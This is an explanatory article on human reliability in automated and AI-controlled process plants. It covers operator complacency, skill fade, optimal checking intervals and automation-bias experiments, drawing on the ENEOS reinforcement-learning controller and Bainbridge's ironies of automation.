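# Human reliability in automated and AI-run process plants: complacency, skill fade and the estimation of operator error

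## The operator's job in an automated process plant

In the process industries, human reliability is the study of how, and how often, the people who run hazardous plants make errors. The plants are refineries, chemical works, gas plants and power stations, where liquids and gases, often hot or under pressure, flow through vessels day and night. Operators once ran these plants largely by hand, but automatic controls now do most of the adjusting. A crew in a control room sets goals for the controls, watches them and steps in when something goes wrong, which engineers call supervisory control. In the last few years, suppliers have added AI systems, some of which advise the crew while others move the valves themselves.

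An operator who turns valves all day makes different errors from one who watches a screen on which little happens. Safety engineers need to estimate how likely these errors are, because a calculation of the risk of a fire or toxic release usually includes the probability that the operator fails to respond in time. Chemical companies have published little data for such estimates, so much of the evidence comes from nuclear control rooms, where the crews, procedures and pace of events differ from those of a refinery.

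### The layers of control on a distillation column

A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. Steam heats the liquid at the bottom, the lighter components rise as vapour, and a condenser at the top turns the vapour back into liquid. The pool of liquid at the bottom has to stay at the right depth. If it falls too low, the pump beneath it runs dry, and if it rises too high, liquid backs up into the column and spoils the separation.

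The basic control loop looks after that depth. A sensor measures it, a controller compares the reading with a target (the set point), and the controller moves a valve to shrink the gap. Most such controllers follow a rule with three terms, called PID for proportional, integral and derivative:

valve position = Kp · e + Ki · ∫e dt + Kd · de/dt

Here e is the gap between set point and reading, and the three K's are constants that an engineer tunes. The proportional term responds to the present gap, the integral term to the gap that has built up over time, and the derivative term to how fast the gap is changing. The integral term keeps moving the valve for as long as any gap remains.

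A column has many such loops, and they disturb one another. Adding steam, for example, changes the level, the pressure and the purity of the product. Advanced process control (APC) is a layer of software above the loops that adjusts many set points at once, usually by using a model to predict how the column will respond. The operator sets its limits and can switch it off. In Chemical Processing's *Tasks to Activities*, David Strobhar, a human factors engineer, describes how these two layers changed the job. Control-room operators once adjusted the process with valve handles that stuck through the control-room wall. PID loops turned them into monitors, and multivariable control, a common form of APC, left them to handle abnormal events.

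The next level is the alarm, a sound and a message indicating that a measurement has crossed a threshold and that the operator should act. If the action fails or comes too late, the safety instrumented system takes over. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, so a fault in the ordinary controls does not necessarily disable it. For example, it cuts off the steam when the column's pressure passes a fixed limit. The operator has a role at each of these levels, which changes with the state of the plant.

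| Level | Normal running | Start-up | Upset | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic control loops | Watches trends, changes an occasional set point | Moves many valves by hand, then switches loops to automatic as the column steadies | Takes a misbehaving loop into manual | Checks that valves have reached their safe positions |
| Advanced process control | Sets its limits | Leaves it off until the column is steady | Often switches it off, because its model fits normal running | Leaves it off |
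| Alarms | Answers them one at a time | Sorts real warnings from those that only reflect cold or empty equipment | Looks for the alarm nearest the cause | Uses the pattern of alarms to see what has failed |
| Safety instrumented system | Leaves it alone, apart from tests | Bypasses certain trips under strict rules, then restores them | Tries to recover before the column reaches a trip limit | Confirms the shutdown, or starts it by hand |

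Most of the handwork thus falls in start-ups and upsets, which on a well-run continuous plant may be months apart.

### Where AI enters

The first reported use of AI to move valves directly in a chemical plant was on a column at the Yokkaichi works of ENEOS Materials in Japan. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Neither PID loops nor APC could hold its level steady while making the most of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Yokogawa, a Japanese supplier of control systems, gave the task to a controller based on reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries moves on a simulator, gets a score for each result and learns to favour the moves that score well. For the next six months the controller only recommended valve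 settings, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the control system, after which the engineers let the controller move the valves itself.

The controller ran for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. Yokogawa (2023) reported that it then ran stably for almost a year while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40°C, and that it used 40% less steam than under manual control. It has now been in use for more than four years.

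The operators still supervise the AI controller. It works within rule-based limits, the plant kept its alarms and automatic shutdowns, and an operator can stop the AI at any time. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, members of the production team describe stopping it as going back to normal operation. For these two valves, normal operation had meant a person moving them by hand, because nothing else had worked. During the 35 days, several operators telephoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was doing things with the valves that they had not thought of. They have since grown comfortable with it, and the team now puts its reliability at 100%. Both reactions are understandable, but they rest on little beyond whether the level held. All three accounts come from Yokogawa or from coverage that it sponsored, and none gives a figure for how often operators check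 the controller or how well they could now run the valves without it.

The technique is spreading. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several coordinated controllers of the same type run the unit that strips acid gases from natural gas. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that in early results the unit used 10–15% less steam and amine (the solvent that absorbs the gases), with a "significant decrease in operator manual intervention". In November 2026 AI control became a standard function in the new version of CENTUM, Yokogawa's main control system, according to the company's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026).

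Other products supply information or advice and leave the valves to the operator. The TotalEnergies refinery at Port Arthur, Texas, has piloted such a system on its delayed coker, a unit that cracks heavy oil residue. Honeywell (2025), the supplier, reported that the system forecast five events, on average 12 minutes before the alarm. Control Global's *Honeywell's predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* explains that the events were dips in steam pressure and that the operators took the corrective action themselves. Twelve minutes is a useful lead, but how far operators should trust the next warning depends on how many warnings were false and how many dips came without one, and neither rate can be worked out from a count of five correct forecasts.

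In *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026), Andreas Bye, who works on a long-running nuclear control-room research project at Halden in Norway, describes further uses of AI. An AI filter could sort the flood of alarms that a disturbance sets off, and a language model could suggest what has gone wrong. Bye treats these uses very differently from a learning controller, which engineers can confine to a few inputs and outputs, test for its one purpose and back up with an independent safety system. A language model that answers open questions can produce confident errors, and Bye contrasts a model that is right 94% of the time with nuclear process control, where people talk about failure rates of around one in a million. An adviser need not be that reliable if the operator catches its mistakes, but safety then depends on the operator's ability to do so.

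Suppliers are already moving beyond systems that only advise operators. Honeywell (2026) announced a platform that both recommends and makes decisions in abnormal situations. It demonstrated the platform live, as a proof of concept, at the Ruwais petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi. Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* (2026) reports that Emerson has launched AI agents for power and water plants, intended to help operators resolve problems faster.

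Researchers compare such systems by their degree of automation, which is how much of the sensing, diagnosis, decision and action the machine does. The Port Arthur adviser senses and predicts, and people do the rest. At Yokkaichi the degree of automation rose while the task stayed the same. During the six-month trial, the machine worked out the valve settings and a person accepted or refused each one. Afterwards the machine also applied them, and the operator went from making about four decisions an hour to making none unless something looked wrong.

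### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Four decades before the Yokkaichi trial, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation changes the operator's job. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper mainly about process plants, starts from a designer who thinks the operator is unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The designer can automate only the tasks they know how to specify, which tend to be the regular and predictable ones. The operator keeps the remaining tasks, which nobody has planned as a job. These are monitoring the automatic system and, rarely, taking over from it.

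Operators need manual control skills to take over from automation. Bainbridge cites studies in which operators moved a process to a new level. Experienced operators made the change smoothly with very few actions, while beginners overshot and oscillated around the target. Judgement of how far and when to move a valve decays without use, so an expert who has only watched for some years may control like a beginner. Such an operator also has trouble interpreting the process's response, since an oscillation may come from the original fault or from the operator's own clumsy correction.

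Taking over manual control also requires knowledge of the plant. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching cannot replace. They also need to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over in response to an alarm has no such time to prepare. Because something has already gone wrong by then, the operator needs more skill than manual operators needed on an ordinary day.

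Monitoring looks easier, but Bainbridge argues that people cannot do it well either. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Plants therefore use alarms, but someone must then notice when the alarms fail. Making the operator write down readings does not solve this problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. The company also expects the operator to check a system that it bought because the system does the job better than a person. The operator cannot follow the calculation in real time and can judge only whether the outcome seems acceptable. The Yokkaichi operators were in this position when they wanted to stop a controller that was working properly.

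Automatic control can also hide a fault. Suppose a leak slowly drains the pool at the bottom of the column. The integral term of the level controller keeps the level on target by closing the outlet valve a little further each hour. An operator who watches the level sees nothing wrong, although the valve position shows evidence of the leak. Once the valve has closed completely, the controller can no longer compensate, the level drops, and the operator has to deal with a leak that is hours old. Bainbridge advised having the automatic system also watch for unusual movements of this kind, and building automation that fails obviously.

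Bainbridge supports her argument with a handful of experiments, some of them on pilots, but gives no counts of errors or accidents in plants. She notes that the argument applies less where shutdown is simple and cheap, because the plant can shut down automatically and nobody need take over, and where alarms are frequent, because operators get plenty of practice during the day. Her case is strongest for a plant that runs reliably for long periods and is costly or dangerous to stop. A distillation column falls in between, because the safety system can stop it, but production is lost and the restart involves much of the manual work.

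Suppliers see the loss of veteran operators as a reason to use AI. According to *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (Hydrocarbon Processing, 2026), which announced the Ruwais platform, AI agents help less experienced operators run a plant as knowledgeably as a veteran. That may well be true on most days. Bainbridge would reply that an operator who follows advice gets no practice in thinking the problem out. She worried that the automated plants of 1983 relied on former manual operators whose skills later recruits could not match. Someone who joined the Yokkaichi crew after 2022 may never have had to hold that column's level by hand for a shift. Whether this matters depends on how often the AI fails, how visible its failures are, and whether the safety system can deal with them without help.

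Bainbridge proposed giving operators a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator, with training in general strategies because no trainer can rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of. The most successful automation may therefore need the most spending on training. Bye suggests what he calls a wild idea, a language model that randomly mixes good and bad advice to keep operators alert. Bainbridge had already warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it.

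### What changes in the errors

A human error probability (HEP) is the estimated chance that a person will fail at a task each time it is required. An HEP of 0.01 means one failure per hundred occasions on average. Analysts estimate it from the type of task and the conditions in which it is done.

The HEP is a probability per occasion, so the number of failures also depends on how often operators have to act. An adjustment every 15 minutes comes to about 35,000 a year. If operators got one in a thousand wrong (an invented figure), there would be about 35 bad adjustments a year, most of them small enough to correct at the next round. Suppose the AI controller then needs a person to take over once a year, and the person, out of practice, fails one time in ten. The HEP has risen a hundredfold, but the expected number of failures has fallen from 35 a year to one in ten years. Yokogawa's claim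 that the controller helps prevent human error and Bainbridge's claim that automation makes the remaining task harder can therefore both be true of the same column. Which effect matters more depends on the possible consequences of a failed takeover.

The job Bainbridge described leads to four kinds of failure. The first is complacency, in which operators check the automation less often than its failure rate and the stakes warrant, and so find a fault late or miss it. The second is automation bias, in which they act on wrong advice, or fail to act because the system did not prompt them. The third is being out of the loop, in which they know too little about the current state of the plant and its automation to take over promptly when they have to. The fourth is skill fade, the loss through long disuse of the ability to perform a task they once learned. An operator whose skills have faded may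 spot a fault in time and understand it but still be unable to steady the column by hand.

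## Why operators check reliable automation less often

A control-room operator has to attend to dozens of loops, a radio, a stack of work permits and whichever unit is giving trouble that day. Checking a controller that is working properly takes time from all of these and usually turns up nothing, and operators learn this from experience. Suppose an operator has no idea at first how often a new controller will misbehave. After n checks that found no fault, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard result in probability, gives a 1/(n + 2) chance that the next check will find one. That is one in ten after eight clean checks and one in a hundred after 98. The next check takes as much effort as the first but is much less likely to find a fault, and other work still needs the operator's attention.

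Economists have studied the same trade-off. Mackowiak and Wiederholt (2011), in *Inattention to Rare Events*, modelled people who plan for different situations but can process only limited information. They end up unprepared for a situation if it is improbable, if the right action in it is unrelated to the right action on a normal day, and if each person gains by acting as the others do. An automated column meets at least the first two conditions, because its controller seldom fails and steadying a level by hand has little in common with watching a trend line.

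A sensible person with too much to do will check reliable automation less often. This is complacency only if they check less often than the risk warrants. Most experiments have measured whether people notice when the automation fails, which is simpler than measuring whether they check often enough.

### Experiments with failing automation

Much of the later work builds on an experiment reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants had to catch themselves. The share it caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high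 every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine caught a constant share were detecting its failures substantially less often than those whose routine kept switching.

When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whatever the pattern of reliability. The misses therefore depended on people having other tasks and on the automation's reliability being steady enough for them to get into the habit of not looking.

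Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian note in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (2017) that the participants in the 1993 experiment were not pilots, and that they caught over 70% of malfunctions when they monitored by hand. However, in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019), Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues cite studies that found complacency in experts as well as novices. They also cite an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the whole job themselves. Participants in the 1993 experiment met repeated failures within two hours, whereas a refinery operator may go a year without seeing a given controller fail, so the experiment shows the direction of the effect but not its size in a control room.

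In *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, Clegg, Vieane and colleagues (2014) describe an experiment closer to a chemical plant. They trained people to run a microworld, a simplified computer simulation of a plant, with an aid that helped them diagnose and manage faults. Some instructions were meant to make participants feel more engaged and accountable, and others less so. After several routine faults, a new fault arrived just as the aid failed, and a second failure followed soon after. At the first failure, people became significantly worse at diagnosing and managing the fault, and the instructions made comparatively little difference.

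An instruction at the start of an experiment is a weak form of accountability, because participants don't risk their jobs in a simulated plant. But it resembles the reminders to stay alert that many companies give operators after a near miss. The result is slightly ambiguous evidence of complacency, because Clegg and colleagues measured how well people coped with the fault, and someone who noticed at once that the aid had failed might still have struggled without it.

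A character flaw does not seem necessary to explain this pattern. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer model of human performance built, like today's neural networks, from simple connected units. The model accounts for the basic complacency effect, the benefit of variable reliability, the influence of task complexity and the effect of automation handing control back to the operator from time to time. Its fit with known results does not prove that people work the same way, but it does make ordinary learning a plausible cause.

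### Vigilance, wandering thoughts and trust

Complacency is easily confused with vigilance decline, the gradual loss of sustained attention over time on a task. The 1993 experiment helps to separate the two. Participants did best when they had only a display to watch, which is the classic setting for vigilance decline. They did worse in the busier condition mainly because of where they put their attention. However, the sessions lasted only 30 minutes, about the longest that Bainbridge thought people could keep watch effectively, so vigilance had little time to decline.

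Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, tried to distinguish disengagement from reduced vigilance by tracking people's eyes. Twelve volunteers aged 24 to 31 supervised a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes. Whenever it made a significant change to altitude, speed, heading or flaps, they had to judge whether the change went in the same direction as the previous one, and accept or reject it. Changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart. Long gaps gave people a reason to disengage, while the length of the session wore down their vigilance. Cameras recorded their eyes in the four seconds before each change, when the display showed only small background movements.

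People reacted more slowly after long gaps. They also looked around the display less, both after long gaps and late in the session, so a camera that only counted glances could not distinguish the two states. Other measures, including blinks and how far the eyelids were open, did distinguish them. Some of the eye measures also predicted reaction speed better than chance, but that is not enough for a device that could warn a shift supervisor. The experiment had twelve people and its longest gap was a minute and a half, so it provides little evidence about a night shift on which nothing happens for hours.

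Mind wandering, or thinking about something other than the task, is another possible cause. In their review, Gouraud and colleagues suggested that complacency might free attention for unrelated thoughts, though they left open which of the two comes first. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018) then tested whether more reliable automation makes the mind wander more. They had 16 people watch an autopilot steer a drone around obstacles on two separate days. The autopilot chose the wrong side in 27 of 67 cases on one day and in five on the other. About every two minutes, participants were asked on a second screen what they had just been thinking about.

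The share of answers reporting unrelated thoughts rose from 30% in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten. The autopilot's reliability made no detectable difference, even though people trusted the error-prone autopilot less. People also did not trust the system more when their minds were wandering. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest effect, and an autopilot that errs 7% of the time would hardly count as reliable in a refinery. Still, the result counts against the idea that operators' minds wander because they trust the machine too much. Their minds may wander during any long, monotonous task, in which case a campaign to make them more sceptical of the automation would not solve the problem.

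Trust is an attitude, and it doesn't always match how often an operator checks a controller. An operator can trust the controller and still look at it every hour, or distrust it and be too busy to look. Early attempts to identify people prone to complacency did not clearly separate trust from checking. Most items on the original questionnaire, from 1993, were about confidence in technology, such as whether people felt safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller.

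Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new questions and gave them to 475 people recruited online. The answers fell into two groups. One concerned handing work to automation when busy, and the other concerned monitoring it, for instance whether constant monitoring is a waste of time. The participants also said how often they would check the automation in five imagined situations, such as riding in a self-driving car with a lot to do. The correlations with this intended checking were:

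| Measure | Correlation with intended checking |
|---|---|
| Dismissive attitude to monitoring | −0.38 |
| General readiness to trust machines | −0.15 |
| Original complacency questionnaire | −0.08 |
| Readiness to hand over work | −0.07 |

The last two are statistically indistinguishable from zero, so how much someone likes automation barely predicts whether they intend to check it. The monitoring questions predicted this better, but a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation between people. Even that is probably an overestimate, because asking people whether monitoring is a waste of time is almost the same as asking how little of it they expect to do. Merritt and colleagues recommend testing the scale on professionals and against real behaviour, for example with eye tracking. Until someone does, plants have no good reason to use it to select operators.

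### How often an operator should check

In 2000 Moray and Inagaki challenged this whole line of research, arguing that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Even an operator who checks at the best possible rate will find some failures late, because nobody can look at everything all the time. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the operator should have looked and then show that the operator looked less often. They wrote that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design", as quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance.

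A simple model with invented figures makes the point concrete. Suppose a controller fails silently λ times an hour on average. Each check costs c in time and attention, and a failure that nobody has noticed costs d an hour. An operator who checks every T hours pays c/T an hour for the checks. Failures happen at random moments between checks, so each runs for T/2 hours on average before the operator finds it. The total is

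cost per hour = c/T + λdT/2

A longer interval saves on checks but lets failures run. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives the cheapest interval:

T* = √(2c/λd)

With c = 1 and d = 200 per hour, a poor controller and a good one in continuous use give these results.

| | λ = 0.01 per hour | λ = 0.0001 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Best checking interval | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Average time before the operator finds a failure | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
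| Failures per year | 88 | 0.9 |
| Hours of unnoticed failure per year | 44 | 4.4 |

The good controller is a hundred times as reliable, and the operator should check it a tenth as often. Failures then go unnoticed for a tenth as many hours in total, but each one lasts ten times as long before anyone sees it. An investigator will find that the operator had not looked at the controller for most of a shift, although on these figures the operator was right to check it so rarely.

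An operator is complacent when the interval between checks is longer than T*. If the operator checks the good controller every 100 hours, the cost rises from 0.20 to 1.01 an hour, about five times the minimum. An operator can easily come to check too rarely without being negligent, because experience gives little information about rare failures. Someone who watches the good controller for 1,000 hours has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. Even 2,000 hours without a failure, roughly a working year, rule out only failure rates above about 0.0015 an hour at 95% confidence. An operator who wanted to be safe against that rate would check every 2.6 hours. Taken literally, the Yokkaichi team's figure of 100% reliability makes λ zero and the best interval infinite.

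Operators can also misjudge how much a failure matters. Checking takes effort from the operator, while the company and its neighbours bear most of the damage from a failure, so the operator may work with too small a value of d. Aerossurance describes a related proposal that Gemma Innes-Jones, a human factors specialist, presented at a chemical engineering conference in 2012. She suggested dropping the word complacency and asking whether the person failed to perceive the risk or perceived it and accepted it. The distinction is useful because better information about failure rates may help someone who has not seen the danger but will do little for someone who has accepted it.

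The formula assumes that damage builds up steadily, which is often false in a process plant. The leak that a level controller hides, for example, may do no visible harm for hours. If all the harm comes two hours after a failure, an operator who checks every ten hours will be too late 80% of the time. Such a plant needs an alarm or an automatic trip, because operators can't reasonably check often enough to prevent the harm.

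Researchers have also applied the idea of an optimal rate to experimental data. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. The paper applies this model to earlier results, in which people with constant, highly reliable automation incurred a higher penalty than necessary but monitored more efficiently over time. This improvement is hard to reconcile with complacency, which should have made their monitoring worse.

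In that model, the best sampling strategy does not depend on the automation's reliability, whereas T* depends directly on the failure rate. Two reasonable cost functions can therefore lead to different conclusions about whether an operator should check a more reliable machine less often. Moray and Inagaki's test is sound in principle, but its result depends on what the analyst includes in the cost function.

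### The dispute over the concept

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, doubt that complacency belongs in science. They use it as their main example of a folk model, an everyday explanation that passes for a scientific one. They argue that it replaces one label with another without breaking the problem into measurable parts. They also think it cannot be disproved. An investigator finds that the operator missed a signal, infers complacency from the miss and then gives complacency as its cause. An operator who checked just as rarely on a day when nothing failed would not be called complacent.

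They also complain that people apply such words to situations where they do not fit. For example, according to Aerossurance, British rail accident investigators, who were not writing about automation, classed "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75% of the track-worker accidents and incidents they examined back to 2005. In one near miss, a team had walked back along an open line in the morning without trouble and did the same after lunch. These workers had misjudged a risk, perhaps for understandable reasons, but they had no automatic system to neglect. Using the same word for their mistake and for a missed controller failure does not explain either very well.

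In reply, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on), mental workload and trust in automation, which Dekker and Hollnagel and others had also attacked. They pointed to many experiments in which researchers measured these states through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own reports. Because these measures are separate from performance, experiments can disprove a theory that links the two. The reply is convincing for those three concepts, but it extends to complacency only if researchers measure operators' checking separately from whether they missed anything.

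Merritt and colleagues cite eye-tracking studies in which people who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. Eye tracking can record how often someone looks whether or not a failure occurs, so researchers don't have to infer poor checking from the missed failure it is meant to explain. They still need to determine how often the person should have looked. Complacency seems to be a usable concept when someone has both measured the rate of checking and worked out a defensible standard for it. Few accident investigators can have both, and without them, calling an operator complacent assigns blame without explaining the error.

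In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) widen their criticism of twenty years earlier. They argue that their field treats the variability of human performance as a fault to remove through training, procedures, design and automation, although most systems work only because people adjust to what the designers did not foresee. An operator who skips a routine look at a steady column to deal with a failing pump, for example, is using the same judgement that the plant relies on in an upset. A rule against skipping the check might make the next upset worse. The weakness of their position is that adjustment can also go wrong slowly and without any signal, as it does when the operator drifts to checking every 100 hours.

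### What raises checking, and its price

Removing the competing work is the best-supported remedy, since people in the 1993 experiment caught failures efficiently when they had nothing else to do. The plant would have to pay someone only to monitor the process. That person's vigilance will also decline, so the plant would have to rotate people through the job, and each newcomer would need time to become familiar with the process.

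People also kept checking the automation when its reliability varied, but no plant will make a good controller less reliable just to keep operators attentive. A more acceptable version is Bainbridge's proposal to return control to the operator from time to time. At Yokkaichi, the 40% saving implies that an hour of manual control would use about two-thirds more steam than an hour under the AI. Manual control would also bring back small adjustment errors, but operators would get practice as well as stay attentive.

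Requiring frequent responses may speed up operators' reactions without keeping their minds on the task. Volunteers tested by Ficarella and colleagues reacted faster when the autopilot often required their input. In the drone experiment by Gouraud and colleagues, participants had to click a button twice for every obstacle, once to acknowledge the avoiding turn and once to acknowledge the return to course. By the end of the session, nearly half of their answers still reported thoughts unrelated to the task. Moving the automated task to the middle of the screen did not eliminate complacency in either of two attempts cited by Merritt and colleagues, probably because people can look straight at a display while thinking about another task.

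A manager can order more checks, but this can be wasteful. The best interval for the good controller in the example is 10 hours. If the operator has to check every hour, the total cost is 1.01 an hour, the same as with a check every 100 hours. The extra checks also take attention that the rest of the plant needs.

It makes more sense to reduce c, the effort each check takes. On the distillation column, engineers could plot the level and the position of the outlet valve on one chart, with the normal range marked, so that operators could spot a hidden leak at a glance. If a check then took a quarter of the effort, the best interval would fall from ten hours to five, and the operator would find a failure after two and a half hours on average instead of five.

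## What operators do when an advisory system is wrong

An advisory system suggests a diagnosis or an action, but the operator has to judge whether the advice fits the plant and decide what to do. Suppose the low-level alarm sounds on the distillation column, and the outlet valve has closed completely. The advisory system attributes the alarm to a level sensor that reads too low, and recommends switching the level controller to manual and opening the valve. This is good advice if the sensor has failed, because the controller would have closed the valve to hold liquid back in response to the false reading, and the real level would now be too high.

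If the real cause is the slow leak from the earlier example, the controller still closes the valve, so the alarm, the falling trend and the closed valve fit both a leak and a failed sensor. Only an independent level gauge can distinguish them, because it would read high if the sensor had failed but reads low if liquid is leaking away. An operator who follows the advice during a leak opens the valve, drains what is left and runs the pump dry.

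Automation bias can cause an error before or after the alarm in this sequence. The valve had been creeping shut for hours, and an operator who did nothing because no message had appeared made an error of omission. Opening the valve on wrong advice is an error of commission. The operator may make this error without looking at the second gauge, after looking at it without taking in the reading, or after seeing that it contradicts the advice and following the advice anyway.

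### Experiments with a wrong diagnosis

The most detailed evidence comes from AutoCAMS, a microworld in which students look after a spacecraft's life-support system. Automatic loops hold the oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits until something fails, such as a valve or a sensor. The operator then has to find the cause and order the right repair, usually with an aid that raises the alarm and displays a diagnosis. Each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, then shows for ten seconds, so the software can record what people looked at before they decided. The researchers also worked out which readings a person needs to confirm each diagnosis, which gave them the kind of standard for checking that Moray and Inagaki had asked for.

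Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students on this task and gave 42 of them an aid. They told these 42 students that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly, over about two hours, and then misdiagnosed the next one. Eighteen of the 42 students (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault.

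The aid had three versions. One displayed only a diagnosis, another added a list of actions, and the most automated version carried out the actions once the student had confirmed them. In each group, between 36% and 50% of students followed the wrong diagnosis. The differences between groups were not significant, but with only 14 students in each, the study could have missed a fairly large one. Students with the most automated version accepted diagnoses faster, and on the hardest faults they tended to skip the tests that would have confirmed the cause.

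Even so, the aid prevented more errors than it caused. Students without it chose the wrong first repair for about 9% of the 19 faults, or roughly 1.7 faults each. Students with it averaged about 0.4, nearly all on the one fault that the aid misdiagnosed.

The share of people who follow wrong advice varies widely between experiments. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey found that 74% of 23 students did so in an earlier version of the task. Manzey and colleagues cite a figure of 21% from another study, by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey. These studies came from the same research group and used much the same aid, so the spread probably reflects small samples and differences in training and task. None of the percentages can be taken as the rate for a refinery.

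Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) compared wrong advice with no advice in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. Participants ran a process control simulation with an aid that worked perfectly for several trials. Then the aid disappeared for one group and gave a wrong diagnosis to another. Both failures made people slower and less accurate, but the wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy far more than losing the aid did.

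Clegg, Wickens and colleagues, in *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, used a similar method with 49 participants and measured correct repairs as a share of all repairs attempted. The share was 0.89 with correct advice, 0.17 when the advice was first wrong, and 0.66 when the aid was later unavailable. Someone who ordered the wrong repair and then the right one would score a half, so these are not shares of people. Every participant received the wrong advice before losing the aid, which may have prepared them for the second failure. The 2015 experiment avoided that problem by using separate groups, and its result was in the same direction. Operators know they must make the diagnosis themselves when the aid disappears, but wrong advice comes in the same kind of message they see on any other day.

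### Why checking did not always help

People sometimes follow wrong advice because they have not checked it, but some follow it even after checking. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, those who followed the wrong diagnosis mostly had not checked it. On the nine faults before the aid's first failure, they had opened 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for those who rejected the diagnosis. In the other experiments, many of those who followed the advice had already opened every reading they needed.

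| Experiment | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Had opened every reading needed to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 74% of 23 | About a fifth of those who followed |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 18 of 42 | 11 of 18 |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 11 of 88 | 5 of 11 |

In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the students who caught the aid's error spent much longer than usual on each reading. Those who followed the advice spent as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right. This suggested they had looked at the contradicting numbers without noticing the contradiction.

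The second experiment tested that idea on 88 other students. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. Six of the 11 who accepted it had not opened all the readings they needed. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these said the nitrogen flow was normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis but could not clearly explain why he had followed it. Only four of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis failed to recall all the readings.

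Manzey and colleagues compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people look at something without noticing it. The students had opened the readings for fault after fault, and the numbers had always matched the aid's diagnosis, so opening them could easily have become a routine step before confirming the repair. The recall test cannot show exactly what went wrong, because someone might have noticed the low flow and then misremembered it. Manzey and colleagues think it unlikely that the students misread the numbers to suit the diagnosis, because the students were well trained and the contradiction was clear. But three of them reported the value that the diagnosis implied, which suggests that expectation played some part.

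This matters for any plant that audits its operators' checks. In the first experiment, 18 students ordered the wrong repair, and a supervisor who read the log would have approved the checking of 11 of them. More checking may not improve accuracy much. Clegg, Wickens and their colleagues tested some participants at five in the morning and others at five in the afternoon. When the advice was wrong, the morning group took more steps to confirm the diagnosis than it did with correct advice, and the afternoon group did not, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

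It might work better to have the operator name another possible cause and predict a reading before looking at it. On the column, the operator would predict that the second gauge will be high if the sensor has failed and low if there is a leak. None of these experiments tried this.

### Whether earlier failures help

The aid gave half of the 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the start of their session, then diagnosed five or 20 faults correctly before it failed again. Two of these 44 students (5%) followed the second wrong diagnosis, compared with nine (20%) of the 44 who had seen no earlier failure. The number of correct diagnoses before the final failure made no detectable difference.

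The early failure also reduced students' trust in the aid, and that trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking hardly slackened, and they opened 97% of the necessary readings over the session, against 92% for students who had seen no failure. This gives some support to Bye's idea of mixing bad advice with good. It also partly answers Bainbridge's worry about lost trust, because a single failure was enough and trust came back. But the longest sessions lasted about two hours, so they do not show how often a plant should repeat the lesson. Giving operators bad advice is also much safer in a simulator than on a running column.

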